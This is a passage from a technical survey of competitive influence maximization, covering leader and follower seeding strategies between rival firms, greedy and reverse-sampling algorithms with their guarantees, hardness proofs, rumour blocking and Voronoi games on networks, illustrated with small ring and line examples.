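Outside constant-sum games, a follower can do worse purely because it sees the leader's choice. Salas works through the textbook case, in which two firms make the same good and the price falls as their total output rises. If they choose their outputs at the same time, they earn equal profits. If one firm chooses first, it produces 50% more than it would have under simultaneous choice. The follower sees this and does best by cutting its own output by a quarter, to keep the price from falling further. The leader's profit rises by an eighth, and the follower's falls by 44%. The follower would be better off if it could not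 see the leader's output and the leader knew this. Something similar could happen with seeds when the two campaigns reduce each other's spread, as they do under cancellation.

### Seeing the seeds or knowing the odds

A player may know how its rival makes decisions without knowing what the rival has decided. Suppose A learns that B tosses a fair coin to choose between v0 and v2. A's best payoff is still 9, so knowing this doesn't help A. If A can also see how the coin landed, it can choose v3 when B chooses v0 and v5 when B chooses v2, and its payoff is 11 in both cases.

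Knowing B's odds helps A when B chooses them badly. If B picks v0 with probability 3/4 and v2 with probability 1/4, then choosing v3 wins A an average of 3/4 × 11 + 1/4 × 7 = 10 people. A gains 1 person on average from knowing B's odds and would gain another from seeing B's seed.

It also matters to the leader whether the follower sees the leader's probabilities or the outcome of the draw. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves that a leader who commits to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in the simultaneous game, provided the follower sees only the probabilities. On the ring, the leader gets 7, while a simultaneous player expects 9, because the follower sees the leader's actual choice. If B could commit to the coin toss and hide the result, it would also expect 9.

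Conitzer explains the point with a small abstract game. Player 1 chooses up or down, player 2 chooses left or right, and the payoffs, with player 1's first, are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

What player 1 can get depends on what player 2 sees:

- If they choose at the same time, up is better for player 1 whatever player 2 does. Player 2 therefore chooses left, and player 1 gets 1.
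- If player 1 visibly commits to down, player 2 replies with right, and player 1 gets 2.
- If player 1 commits to a fair coin toss and player 2 knows only that, left and right are equally good for player 2. If player 2 chooses right, player 1 gets 2.5 on average.
- If player 2 also sees how the coin landed, player 2 replies to up with left and to down with right. Player 1 then averages only 1.5, and would do better to choose down every time.

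Announcing "down" would achieve nothing if player 1 could still switch to "up", because player 2 would expect the switch. Conitzer stresses that a leader must be unable to go back on its choice and that the follower must see it. Free samples meet both conditions, since a firm can hardly ask for them back and other people can find out who has them. Committing to probabilities is much harder, because a follower who watches a single launch sees who got the samples but cannot tell whether the firm drew those names at random or with what odds.

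The 2.5 also depends on player 2 choosing right. At a fair coin toss, player 2 has no reason to prefer right, and if player 2 chooses left, player 1's average drops to 0.5. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) proves that this weakness is typical. If the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn from any continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader's best commitment is either a definite choice or a mixture at which another best reply by the follower would hurt the leader. Constant-sum games are the exception, because when the follower is indifferent between replies, the leader is too. On the ring, for example, A has five equally good replies to B's coin toss, and B gets 9 against all of them.

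In Conitzer's game, player 1 can make right strictly better for player 2 by choosing down slightly more often than up, say 51% of the time, and still average 2.49. That works only if player 2 can tell 51% from 49%. Suppose player 2 has seen one earlier round and assumes that player 1 favours the move chosen in that round. Player 2 then chooses right 51% of the time, and player 1 averages about 1.5, again less than the 2 from always choosing down. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) shows that a leader's advantage from committing to probabilities can disappear completely when the follower has only a limited number of observations.

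Committing to probabilities therefore suits repeated contests. Korzhyk and colleagues study airport police who vary their checkpoints from day to day while a possible attacker watches and learns the pattern. A company that launches a new game every season may reveal its habits in the same way. A firm that launches only once should assume a rival will see either its actual seeds or nothing.

### Which view fits which market

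The follower's view suits a late entrant with good market research. Carnes and colleagues assume that A knows B's early adopters and stays hidden until its launch. A needs this knowledge to compute a best reply, and B has not prepared for one because A is hidden. In their experiments, B chooses its seeds without knowing that A will enter, so the leader's formula does not describe B's choice even though B moves first.

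Market research can also be wrong. Suppose B tosses its coin between v0 and v2, and A's research identifies the right hub with probability q. If A seeds the person opposite the indicated hub, A wins 11 when the research is right and 7 when it is wrong, for an average of 7 + 4q. A therefore averages 10.6 if the research is right nine times in ten, and 9, the same as with no research, if it is right half the time. If it is right less than half the time, A does worse by trusting it than by ignoring it.

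Carnes and colleagues offer a rough measure of how much A gains from knowing B's seeds. They simulated the contest among 8,392 physicists linked by joint papers, with 100 seeds for B. To win 300 to 400 people, A needed about 15% more seeds when it picked the people with the most links than when it used the greedy algorithm with B's seeds as an input. Carnes and colleagues suggest that A could use this comparison to decide how much to pay for the information. The comparison is imperfect because the greedy algorithm also takes better account of how A's own seeds overlap, so some of the 15% would remain if A knew nothing about B. On the other hand, the simple method also used some knowledge of B's seeds, since it chose only among people B had not seeded. A cleaner test would run the same algorithm with and without B's seeds as an input.

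The simultaneous view fits rivals who launch on the same day, or a little apart if the later one has to fix its seeds before it can learn the earlier one's, because what each player knows when choosing matters more than the date. A long gap would also give the earlier product a head start in spreading, which needs a change to the spread rule. Korzhyk and colleagues argue that the simultaneous game may be the better model whenever watching the other side costs a lot or reveals little. Rivals can easily watch a firm give samples to journalists at a public event, but they would struggle to see the private messages it sends to selected customers.

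Large networks have so many possible seed sets that researchers often simplify the simultaneous game. *Effectiveness of Centrality Measures for Competitive Influence Diffusion in Social Networks* assumes that no firm dominates the market and that none knows the others' choices in advance. Each firm then chooses among nine methods for picking seeds. An equilibrium of this smaller game is weaker than an equilibrium in seed sets, because a firm that can't gain by switching to another of the nine methods might still gain by using a seed set that none of the methods produces.

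An incumbent that expects a competitor to enter the market is in the leader's position. *A Stackelberg viral marketing design for two competing players* (Lindamulage De Silva, Varma and colleagues, 2023) models two firms that divide advertising budgets among regions instead of choosing individual people. The follower acts late enough to observe what the leader has done. A firm's strength in a region is the rate at which its service spreads, which advertising raises, divided by the rate at which customers leave. The follower eventually takes a region's whole market if its strength exceeds the leader's by at least a fixed margin, which is needed because the leader's customers are already settled. Otherwise, the leader takes the whole market. If the margin is 0.5 and the leader has a strength of 2, the follower needs at least 2.5 to win the region. The leader must therefore decide which regions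 to make too expensive to attack and which to give up. The paper uses the pessimistic version of the leader's problem, in which the leader prepares for the most damaging of the follower's best replies.

Sometimes the firms can choose when to launch as well as whom to seed. On the ring, each firm would rather go second and win 11 than go first and win 7, so both have a reason to wait. On the star, each would rather go first and win 17, so both have a reason to rush. A firm that can no longer wait in a market like the ring can partly protect itself by tossing the coin to choose between v0 and v2. It then wins 7 if its rival learns the result, which is the most any visible seed could earn, and at least 9 on average if the rival doesn't.

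## Computing the best reply to known competitor seeds

On the 18-person ring, A can find its best single reply to v0 by checking 17 people. With two seeds there are 136 pairs to check, and with 100 seeds among thousands of people no computer could get through the list. The usual substitute is the greedy algorithm, run with B's seeds already in place. Carnes and colleagues worked it out for their two cascade models. The procedure is:

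1. Fix I_B, and treat everyone else as a candidate.
2. Draw many random copies of the network, settling by chance which links are on in each.
3. For each candidate, add that person to the seeds A has chosen so far, let both products spread over every copy, and average the number of people A wins.
4. Give a seed to the candidate with the highest average.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until A has used its k seeds.

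The only difference from the one-firm version is that B's product also spreads in step 3. A person who would reach many people without competition scores badly if B reaches those people first.

### Two seeds on the ring

On the ring every link is certain to transmit, so one copy of the network is enough. Suppose B has seeded v0, A has two seeds, and a coin settles ties. The first seed goes to v3, which wins 11 people. The candidates for the second seed are:

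| Second seed | What it adds to v3 | A's total |
|---|---|---|
| v1 or v5 | That person | 12 |
| An outer friend of v0 | That person | 12 |
| v2 or v4 | Half of a tie, at v1 or v5 | 11.5 |
| An outer friend of v2 or v4 | Nothing | 11 |

Greedy therefore ends with 12 people, while the best pair, v1 and v5, wins 13. These two are on either side of B's hub, so B keeps only v0 and its four outer friends. Greedy picks neither v1 nor v5 at the first step because each wins only 7 people alone, and by the second step v3 has already won most of the people they could add.

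Greedy gets 92% of the best total here. A could try to improve the result by swapping one seed at a time. If greedy chose v1 as its second seed, replacing v3 with v5 gives the best pair. If it instead chose an outer friend of v0, which was equally good at that step, no single swap raises the total above 12.

### Why the exact best reply is hard to find

Carnes and colleagues prove that finding the best reply is NP-hard by a reduction from *set cover*, a standard hard problem. In one version of set cover, there are m radio stations and n towns, each station reaches some of the towns, and the question is whether some k stations reach all the towns between them. Any such question can be turned into a seeding problem:

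1. Make one person for each station and one for each town, and link a station to a town if the station reaches it.
2. Give B a single seed, two steps from every town, with a separate go-between on each path.
3. Give each town κ extra friends who know nobody else, where κ is a large number.

A has k seeds, and every link is certain to transmit. If some set of k stations reaches all the towns, A seeds those stations. A then reaches every town in one step, before B, and wins all n towns and their friends, which is n(κ + 1) people.

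Now suppose no k stations are enough. Then wherever A puts its seeds, some town is more than one step from all of them. Seeding a town, a go-between or an extra friend doesn't help, because such a seed is within one step of only one town, and a station that reaches that town would do just as well. At the town A has missed, A can at best tie with B at two steps. In the distance-based model, people pick one of their nearest seeds at random. A has at most k seeds at that distance and B has one, so B wins the town, and each of its friends, with probability at least 1/(k + 1). On average, A loses at least (κ + 1)/(k + 1) people there. There are only m + n stations and go-betweens, so if κ is larger than (k + 1)(m + n), A can't make up the loss by winning them.

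A fast method for computing best replies would therefore let us answer any set cover question by checking whether A's best total reaches n(κ + 1). The same network, with a larger κ, works for the wave model, where people copy a friend.

This argument doesn't involve chance, so the difficulty comes from the competition. Without a competitor, the problem is easy when every link runs both ways and always transmits influence, because a firm can seed one person in each of the k largest connected parts of the network.

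### Why each extra seed adds less

The greedy algorithm's 63% guarantee requires A's payoff to be monotone and submodular in A's seeds. Carnes and colleagues prove this for the distance-based model by looking at one person, u, with the links already drawn. Let S be a set of A's seeds and T a larger set that contains S. They compare how much adding a new seed x to S and to T raises the probability that u adopts A.

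- **T has a seed closer to u than any of B's.** With T, u adopts A for certain, so x adds nothing. With S, x adds nothing or something.
- **Neither set has a seed closer than B's, and x is further away than B's nearest seed.** Then x adds nothing to either set.
- **Neither set has a seed closer than B's, and x is closer.** Then x raises the probability to 1 in both cases. It was at least as high with T, so x adds no more to T than to S.
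- **Neither set has a seed closer than B's, and x is at exactly the same distance.** If A has a seeds at that distance and B has b, the probability rises from a/(a + b) to (a + 1)/(a + b + 1).

The increase in the last case is

b / ((a + b)(a + b + 1)),

which gets smaller as a grows. Against one B seed, A's first seed at that distance adds 1/2, the second adds 1/6 and the third 1/12. T has at least as many seeds there as S, so x again adds no more to T. Adding up over all the people in the network and averaging over the random links keeps the inequality, so A's whole payoff is submodular.

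The wave model needs further argument only when x is as far from u as B's nearest seed is. In that case, x can give u new friends to copy, all certain to have adopted A, and can raise the chance that the friends u might already copy have A. With T in place, x adds fewer new friends, u chooses among at least as many people, and the existing friends' chance of having A has less room to rise. Carnes and colleagues turn this into a proof by working outward from the seeds one step at a time.

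Lin and Lui note that Bharathi and colleagues also used the greedy algorithm to compute a best reply in 2007, in another extension of the cascade model. Every link in that extension has a random delay, and the algorithm has the same 1 − 1/e guarantee. The proof is shorter because ties never happen. Once the links and delays are drawn, a new A seed adds only the people it reaches before every other seed does, and there are fewer such people when A already has more seeds.

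No fast algorithm can guarantee a better fraction on every network unless P = NP. This is because when B's only seed has no connections, A's problem is the same as the one-firm problem, for which Kempe and colleagues proved that limit.

### What the estimates cost

Greedy's usual guarantee is 1 − 1/e − ε, where ε allows for errors in its estimates of A's payoff. It holds if every estimate is within ε·OPT/(2k) of the true value, where OPT is the payoff of the true best reply.

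1. The candidate with the highest estimate may not be the best one. But each of the two estimates is off by at most ε·OPT/(2k), so A loses at most ε·OPT/k by choosing the wrong candidate.
2. The best candidate would close at least 1/k of the gap between A's current total and OPT, as in the one-firm proof. So each step leaves at most (1 − 1/k) of the old gap, plus ε·OPT/k.
3. After k steps, the first part is less than OPT/e, and the errors add up to at most ε·OPT.

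A therefore wins at least (1 − 1/e − ε)·OPT people. With ε = 0.1, that is 53% of the best possible.

Estimates this accurate require many simulations. Lin and Lui derive a sufficient number, which grows with k² and 1/ε². For a network of 1,899 people with k = 50 and ε = 0.1, their formula gives about 38 million simulations of each candidate set, even if A could win the whole network. Researchers usually run the simple greedy algorithm with 10,000, far fewer than the proof requires, though its seeds tend to be good anyway.

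A shortcut called CELF reduces the number of candidates whose gains must be recomputed. Because gains never grow as A adds seeds, a candidate's old gain is an upper limit on its new one. The algorithm can sort the candidates by old gain, recompute from the top, and stop once a recomputed gain is at least as large as every old gain further down. On the ring, after it finds that adding v1 to v3 gains 1 person, it can skip v0's outer friends, whose old gains were at most 1.

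### When some people cost more than others

A celebrity costs more to recruit than a student. If person v costs c_v and A has a total budget, the natural change is to add the affordable person with the largest gain per unit of cost. Carnes and colleagues cite a result by Sviridenko to extend the 63% guarantee to recruits with different costs.

But the ratio rule alone doesn't have that guarantee. Suppose B has seeded v0 on the ring, each of v0's outer friends costs 1, everyone else costs 12, and A can spend 12. Under the rule, A seeds an outer friend first, because each one brings 1 person per unit of cost and v3 brings only 11/12. A can then no longer afford v3, and ends up seeding all four outer friends and winning 4 people, when v3 alone would have won 11. Sviridenko's algorithm avoids this by also trying every affordable starting set of up to three people and completing each one with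 the ratio rule. This keeps the guarantee but takes far longer on a large network.

Carnes and colleagues also show how to handle people who may turn down a free sample. They add an imaginary person for each real one, joined to that person by a single link whose probability is the chance of acceptance, and A seeds the imaginary people. Extra rivals are also easy to handle, because they affect A in the same way as one competitor that holds all their seeds.

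### A test on 8,392 physicists

Carnes and colleagues tested the follower's algorithm on their network of physics co-authors. The 8,392 authors fall into 461 separate groups, the largest with 7,034 members. Each link was active with probability 0.1.

B chose 100 seeds, a little over 1% of the network, without expecting a competitor. It either picked the people with the most links (high degree), picked those with the lowest average distance to everyone else (centrality), or ran the one-firm greedy algorithm. A then chose between 1 and 100 seeds, either by running the greedy algorithm with B's seeds in place or by applying the degree or centrality method to the people B had not chosen.

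The greedy algorithm won more people for A than the simple methods did in every experiment. Its margin over choosing the highest-degree seeds was modest. The 15% difference in seeds mentioned earlier comes from the wave model with B choosing by degree.

B's method made a much larger difference to A:

- When B chose by degree, B kept the larger share even after A had used 100 seeds of its own.
- When B chose by centrality or by one-firm greedy, A overtook B with considerably fewer seeds than B had.
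- A's first seed won more than 90 people against a greedy B, and a little more than 10 against a B that chose by degree.

One-firm greedy, the best method for a firm alone, left B with the smallest share once A, an unexpected competitor, had enough seeds. High degree, which picks the people with the most links, left B with the largest share whenever A had more than 5 seeds. Carnes and colleagues explain that one-firm greedy picks each seed for the people it would add if nobody else were competing. This probably spreads the seeds out and leaves each one to hold an area alone, so A can take the area by seeding one well-placed person there. The people with the most links often know each other, which wastes seeds when there is no competitor but makes the area around them harder to take.

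"Market share" here means a share of the people who adopted either product. When each link had a 10% chance of working, the two products together reached fewer than 15% of the authors in the runs where B chose high-degree seeds. As A added seeds, the combined total grew more slowly than A's own total, so A's growth came partly from new customers and partly from B's.

The experiment tested three methods for choosing B's seeds, on one network with one link probability. None of the methods accounts for the other player's reply. The results show that seeds chosen by one-firm greedy can be vulnerable to such a reply. Choosing high-degree nodes worked best of the three, but untested methods might do better.

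### Tracing influence backwards

Simulating the spread forwards is wasteful because A has to repeat the work for every candidate. The reverse sampling method that Borgs and colleagues invented for one firm starts from the people A wants to win. Lin and Lui adapted it to two products in 2014, in an algorithm called TCIM (Two-phase Competitive Influence Maximization). To make one sample, it does the following:

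1. Pick a random person, r.
2. Follow the links into r backwards, deciding by chance whether each link is on, then follow the links into those people, and so on.
3. On meeting a B seed, finish the people at that distance and stop. Anyone further away would reach r too late.

The sample lists everyone who could win r for A. A seed closer than B's wins r outright, and a seed at the same distance is a tie, which the tie rule settles. The *score* of a set of A seeds is the probability that r adopts A in that sample. Since r is a random person,

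f(I_A | I_B) = n × (average score of I_A),

where n is the number of people in the network. On the ring with B on v0, seed v3 scores 1 if r is one of the 11 people it wins, and 0 otherwise. Its average score is 11/18, and 18 times that is 11.

TCIM draws one large set of samples and runs the greedy algorithm on the total score. Each sample gives information about every candidate. If the samples estimate the payoff of every set of k seeds to within ε·OPT/2, the payoff of the result is again at least 1 − 1/e − ε times the best possible.

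The number of samples needed is proportional to n/OPT. If A can win only one person in a thousand, most samples contain nobody useful to A, and the algorithm needs many more of them. OPT is unknown at the start, so the first of TCIM's two phases finds a safe lower limit for it, and the second draws the samples and picks the seeds. The running time is proportional to

c(k + ℓ)(m + n) log n / ε²,

where m is now the number of links and the guarantee fails with probability at most 1/n^ℓ. The factor c depends on the tie rule. It is a constant if one product wins all ties, it grows with k in the distance-based model, and it grows with k × n in the wave model, where the algorithm has to work out who copies whom for each candidate.

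On the network of 1,899 people, TCIM found seeds about as good as CELF's and was 100 to 1,000 times faster with ε = 0.1 and 1,000 to 10,000 times faster with ε = 0.5. On a network of 75,879 users of the review site Epinions, with 508,837 links, it chose 50 seeds within six minutes at ε = 0.1 and within 23 seconds at ε = 0.5. TCIM guarantees only 13% of the best payoff at ε = 0.5, but its seeds on the smaller network were nearly as good as those with ε = 0.1. The guarantee is a lower bound for the worst network, so it is a poor guide to A's payoff on an ordinary one.

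### When A can only guess B's seeds

A often has only a rough idea of whom B has recruited. *Analyzing competitive influence maximization problems with partial information* (Lin and Lui, 2015) extends TCIM to the case where A knows only the probability D(u) that each person u is a B seed. A then tries to maximize its average payoff over B's possible seed sets. If A chooses someone B has seeded, B keeps that person. The guarantee carries over because an average of submodular functions is submodular. The algorithm hardly changes. When the backward search reaches a person u, it treats u as a B seed with probability D(u).

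Lin and Lui tested this on a network of 15,233 physicists with 50 seeds for each player. B used one of three methods. A either assumed one particular method or used a mixed guess that gave each a probability of one third. In the wave model, A won these numbers of people:

| A's assumption about B | B used one-firm greedy | B used degree | B used centrality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed guess | 587 | 624 | 650 | 620 |
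| One-firm greedy | 645 | 526 | 515 | 562 |
| Degree | 373 | 694 | 614 | 560 |
| Centrality | 202 | 463 | 753 | 472 |

Committing to a wrong guess about B's method can greatly reduce the number of people A wins. If A assumes centrality and B has used one-firm greedy, A wins 202 people instead of 645. With the mixed guess, A wins 9% to 14% fewer people than with a correct guess, but more than with any wrong one. The test favours the mixed guess, though, because B's true method is always one of the three that A has allowed for.

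The algorithm also decides independently whether each person is a B seed, so it ignores any correlation between them. If B has seeded exactly one of v0 and v2 on the ring, with equal probability, the algorithm samples both as seeds a quarter of the time and neither a quarter of the time. Drawing B's whole seed set at once for each sample would fix this, and the guarantee would still hold.

The table also gives a reason not to treat choosing high-degree seeds as a general rule for B when a competitor may appear. When A guesses correctly, it wins least against a B that used one-firm greedy, and the order is the same on the Epinions network. Carnes and colleagues, however, found A's first seed to be worth far more against such a B. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Lin and Lui report A's total and not B's, and because in their model each link into a person is less likely to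 transmit the more such links there are.

### Blocking a rumour before a deadline

If the follower, A, instead wants to stop B, the value of A's seeds is the number of people B would win alone minus the number B wins with A present. *Time-Critical Adversarial Influence Blocking Maximization* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2025) adds a deadline, because a correction that arrives after a vote, for example, is useless.

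The deadline can change the best seed. On the ring with B on v0, seeding v3 saves 11 people if the spread runs to the end. If only the first step counts, B reaches v1, v5 and v0's outer friends, so seeding v3 saves nobody, while seeding v1 saves one person.

Shi and colleagues prove that blocking has diminishing returns under three tie rules: A wins ties, B wins ties, or each person has a fixed order of preference among the people who might persuade them. The proof requires both messages to use the same links. Once the links are drawn, each possible A seed saves a fixed group of people, those whom B would have reached in time and the seed reaches soon enough. A set of seeds saves everyone in any of its seeds' groups. A new seed adds only the people not already in one of these groups, and there are fewer of them as the set grows. This argument fails if the two messages travel over different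 links, which fits He and colleagues' report that blocking need not have diminishing returns in such cascades.

Their algorithm, BIS, samples in both directions. Forward simulations from B's seeds estimate how likely each person is to hear the rumour, and backward samples find who could reach that person in time. Sampling only backwards can waste seeds on protecting people the rumour would never have reached. BIS guarantees (1 − 1/e − ε)(1 − γ) of the best possible result, where γ is the error allowed in the forward estimates.

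Tests of BIS used four networks of 1,461 to 400,727 people or items, with 100 rumour seeds and a deadline of three steps. BIS came close to the greedy algorithm's results and was at least 1,000 times faster. Greedy was too slow to finish on the two largest networks. Choosing the people with the most links did worst. Two recent evolutionary methods, which have no such guarantee, beat BIS by about 2% on one network under two tie rules, but were slower in every test.

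### Converting the competitor's seeds

In the follower's formula, A chooses seeds from V \ I_B, so B may already have signed up the most influential people. *Influence Maximization via Vertex Countering* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lets A win over some of B's seeds instead of recruiting new people.

This version is simpler because converting a seed changes its product but not its position, so every message still reaches the same people at the same time. The value of a converted seed therefore doesn't depend on which others A converts. Suppose B holds both v0 and v3 on the ring. Converting v0 wins A 7 people, converting v3 wins 11, and converting both wins 18, the sum of the two. A only has to estimate the value of each seed and convert those with the highest values. Choosing greedily loses nothing, and the guarantee rises from 1 − 1/e − ε to 1 − ε.

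The exact problem is still intractable, because comparing two seeds can require exact values. Xie and colleagues estimate these values by reverse sampling, which is up to 10,000 times faster than greedy simulation. They also found that a method that accounts for competition won 17% more people on average than one that ignores it. In a case study on the social network Orkut, where the companies had already seeded the most influential 1% of users, converting seeds won far more people than adding new ones. This comparison doesn't include the price of each seed, and a person who has already chosen and recommended B's product would probably cost more to recruit than someone who hasn't chosen a product.

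### Several networks, communities and lost guarantees

People use more than one social network, and a campaign can pass between them. In *Competitive Influence Maximization Across Social Networks*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2025) propose a cascade in which two products spread over several platforms at once. They choose seeds greedily and report significantly better results than traditional methods on real and artificial networks. Greedy keeps its 63% guarantee if each person's accounts are joined by links that always transmit and both products have the same chance of passing along every link, because the platforms then amount to one large network and Carnes and colleagues' proof applies. If one product spreads more easily than its rival on one platform, A's payoff can lose the diminishing returns this guarantee relies on, as it did in the six-person network where one link carried only B.

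Other recent methods look for good seeds quickly, without the guarantee. *Community-Based Efficient Algorithms for User-Driven Competitive Influence Maximization in Social Networks* uses a threshold model in which people first become interested and then choose a product. Its main heuristic divides the network into communities, finds the people B would win, collects everyone in the same community who could influence them, and seeds the members of this group with the most outgoing links. Liu and colleagues, who introduced the model in 2024, proved a guarantee only for seeds that all lie in one community.

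On a network of 643 political blogs, with 30 seeds for each player, the heuristic won A 370 blogs and Liu and colleagues' algorithm won 239. A general-purpose optimization program, stopped after ten minutes, found seeds that won 430, so the heuristic was at least 14% below the best possible result. No such check was feasible on a network of 317,080 people, where the heuristic won 174,543 with 30 seeds for each player and a genetic algorithm from the same paper won 18,391. With 40 seeds for each player, the genetic algorithm won 124,512. Without a guarantee or a second method for comparison, A would have had no sign that the genetic algorithm's 30-seed result was so poor.

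Fixed thresholds, which this model uses, are one way to lose diminishing returns. The proof of greedy's guarantee then fails, because it requires the gains from adding each remaining optimal seed alone to sum to at least the gap to OPT. Suppose A has two seeds, and 1,000 people adopt A only after both p and q have. Seeding p or q alone wins only that person. If two other people each have one certain follower, greedy chooses those two and wins 4 people, when p and q would have won 1,002. More simulations don't help, because the estimates were right. CELF's shortcut also fails, because a candidate's old gain is no longer an upper limit on its current gain.

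In 2015, Lin and Lui called the general problem without submodularity an open question, and a hardness result by Borodin, Filmus and Oren rules out a good guarantee for a broad family of models. A can still get a guarantee for its own case. Lu, Chen and Lakshmanan proposed *sandwich approximation*, which runs the greedy algorithm on a submodular function that is never smaller than A's real payoff. The number of people A would win without B is such a function if it is submodular and B can only reduce A's payoff. Suppose greedy finds seeds that would win 500 people without B and 400 with B present. The 500 is at least 63% of the most A could win without B, and therefore at least 63% of OPT. The 400 is 80% of the 500, so it is at least 51% of OPT. The guarantee is better when the two counts are closer, and A can calculate it as soon as it has chosen its seeds.

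## Choosing seeds before a competitor who will reply

When B leads and expects A to reply, it can in principle find its best choice in four steps:

1. List every seed set within B's budget.
2. For each set, compute A's best reply.
3. Count the people B would keep after that reply.
4. Choose the set that keeps the most.

If the payoffs always add up to the number of people, B's best seeds are the ones that leave A's best reply with the fewest people. With 100 people and five seeds each, B has about 75 million possible sets and A has about 58 million replies to each, for a total of more than four quadrillion combinations.

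### Eleven people in a line

Suppose 11 people stand in a line, numbered 1 to 11. Every link is certain to transmit, the players split ties equally, and A has one seed. These are the results of some of B's choices:

| B's seeds | A's best reply | A wins | B keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 or 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 and anyone else | Next to 6, on the side without B's other seed | 5 | 6 |
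| 3 and 9 | Anyone from 4 to 8 | 3 | 8 |

Seeding person 9 adds 3 people to B's total when B has no other seeds but 5 when B already has person 3, so the leader's payoff does not have diminishing returns. This happens because A's reply changes. If A always stayed on person 4, person 9 would add 5 people in both cases. But when B has only person 9, A moves to person 8 and B gets only 3 people.

The greedy algorithm starts with person 6, the best single seed. No second seed then helps, because B can guard only one side of person 6 and A takes the 5 people on the other. B keeps 6 people out of a possible 8, or 75%, which happens to be exactly the guaranteed share for two seeds. On a line of 101 people, B keeps 51 with greedy but 76 with seeds on persons 26 and 76. Greedy then gets only 67% of the best result, so its guarantee doesn't hold for the leader.

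Replacing seeds one at a time can improve on greedy's choice. Suppose that on the line of 11, greedy picks person 6 and then places its useless second seed on person 1. Replacing person 6 with person 8 raises B's total to 7.5, and then replacing person 1 with person 3 raises it to 8.

On a line, B can also work backwards from a target. To hold A to t people, where t is a whole number, B can leave at most t people beyond each of its end seeds. It can leave at most 2t − 1 people between neighbouring seeds, because A wins (m + 1)/2 people from a gap of m. With k seeds, B can therefore defend a line of up to 2tk + 1 people, which is 13 people for two seeds and a target of 3. With a target of 2.5, two seeds can defend only 10 people, so B cannot hold A to 2.5 on a line of 11.

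### Why the leader's problem is harder

Most networks have no such shortcut, so B has to solve A's NP-hard problem to evaluate even one candidate set.

In location theory, the follower's problem is the *medianoid* problem and the leader's is the *centroid* problem. *An Optimal Algorithm for the Indirect Covering Subtree Problem* (2010) reports that the centroid problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete on general networks. Σ₂ᵖ is the class of questions of the form "is there a choice that holds up against every reply?", and most computer scientists believe it is harder than NP. A can check that a reply wins 500 people by running the spread, but to check that a seed set keeps 500 people, B has to rule out every reply that would leave B with fewer.

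The leader's problem is NP-hard even on a line if links have different lengths and some people are worth more than others. But the 2010 paper gives a fast exact algorithm for when the follower has only one seed and the network is a tree, meaning it has no loops.

Kostka, Oswald and Wattenhofer studied the problem for rumours in 2008. In their model, a leader and then a follower choose separate groups of people to start two rumours, which spread without any element of chance. They used ideas from location theory to prove that both players' problems are NP-hard, even in a very restricted version. They also proved that even approximating the leader's best choice is NP-hard, a result that Tanınmış, Aras and Altınel (2019) highlight in *Influence Maximization With Deactivation In Social Networks*. In many models, the greedy algorithm guarantees the follower about 63% of the best possible spread,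 but the leader has no comparable guarantee here.

Kostka and colleagues then analysed several heuristics, or rules of thumb, for choosing the starting people. Choosing the people with the smallest average distance to everyone else is a sensible rule that can fail the leader. On the line of 11, it picks person 6 and one of that person's neighbours, who together keep only 6 people after the competitor replies.

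Bharathi, Kempe and Salek, whose cascade with random delays gives the follower the 63% guarantee, also discussed "first mover" strategies. These are seed sets that aim for the widest expected spread against a competitor who replies perfectly. Their guarantee doesn't cover the leader, and Tanınmış and colleagues describe their treatment of the first player as brief. Their model does make B's position easy to write down. Ties never happen, and the total number of adopters doesn't depend on who owns which seeds, so B's payoff is

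σ(I_A ∪ I_B) − f(I_A | I_B).

If A's reply wins 100 people, B loses only those who would otherwise have chosen B. B therefore has a reason to choose seeds that make its own people a poor target for A, even if those seeds would reach fewer people without a competitor. This fits Carnes and colleagues' finding that high-degree seeds, which are not the best for a firm alone, did best against a reply.

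Another spread rule can restore diminishing returns. According to Tanınmış and colleagues, Clark and Poovendran (2011) showed that both players' payoffs are submodular in a model where each step of the spread depends only on the network's current state.

### Networks where the second player always wins

Kostka and colleagues also found networks, such as the 18-person ring, where the second player can convince more people than the first, whatever the first does. On the star, the first player can always convince more. The smallest network known to Gerbner, Mészáros and colleagues to favor the second player, described in *Advantage in the discrete Voronoi game* (2013), is a ring of six people with one extra friend attached to every second person. The second player can always win 5 of the 9 people.

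Gerbner and colleagues prove that the follower's share can come as close to 100% as one likes, even with one seed each. Their network works like this:

1. Label each person in the core with d whole numbers, none of them negative, that add up to d². Link two people if moving one unit from one number to another turns one label into the other.
2. The network has d corners, where one number is d² and the rest are 0. Attach a large crowd of extra friends to each corner. A person whose i-th number is x is d² − x steps from the i-th corner.
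3. Wherever B puts its seed in the core, the largest number in that person's label is at least d, because the average is d. A seeds the person for whom that number is lower by d − 1 and every other number is higher by 1.

A is now one step closer than B to every corner except one. With d = 10 and very large crowds, A wins about 90% of the network. B does no better by seeding someone in a crowd, because A can reply as if B had seeded the corner.

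The leader, B, is much safer on a tree. Every tree has a central person whose removal leaves no piece with more than half the people. If B seeds that person, A's single seed can win people in only one piece, so B keeps at least half. A ring has no such person, because removing anyone leaves all the others connected.

The follower is also guaranteed a minimum share when each player has one seed. If B seeds someone with Δ friends, the shortest path from that person to anyone else goes through one of those friends, so at least one friend is closer than B's seed to at least 1/Δ of the others. A can seed that friend. If B seeds the centre of the 18-person star, Δ is 17 and A gets exactly 1 of the other 17 people.

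The outcome also depends on when the leader commits. Suppose two firms each place several shops along a circle or a straight road, with customers everywhere along it. If the firms take turns, the second can win by a tiny margin, according to *On One-Round Discrete Voronoi Games* (2019). If the first firm must place all its shops before the second starts, the first can always win, according to *Voronoi Game on Graphs* (2014).

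### Exact answers on small networks

A two-level integer program represents the leader's problem with a yes-or-no variable for each person B might seed and A's whole optimization problem as a constraint. Solvers can build up a short list of A's replies instead of listing them all. They find B's best seeds against the replies on the list, then compute A's true best reply to those seeds. If that reply leaves B with less than expected, they add it to the list and repeat. B's best result against the short list is an upper limit on what B can keep, and B's result against the true best reply is a lower limit. B's seeds are optimal when the two limits are equal.

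On the line of 11, suppose the list contains only A's reply on person 4. Against that reply, B keeps 10 people by seeding persons 3 and 5, which surround A. But A's best reply to those seeds is person 6, which leaves B with 5 people, so the solver adds person 6 to the list.

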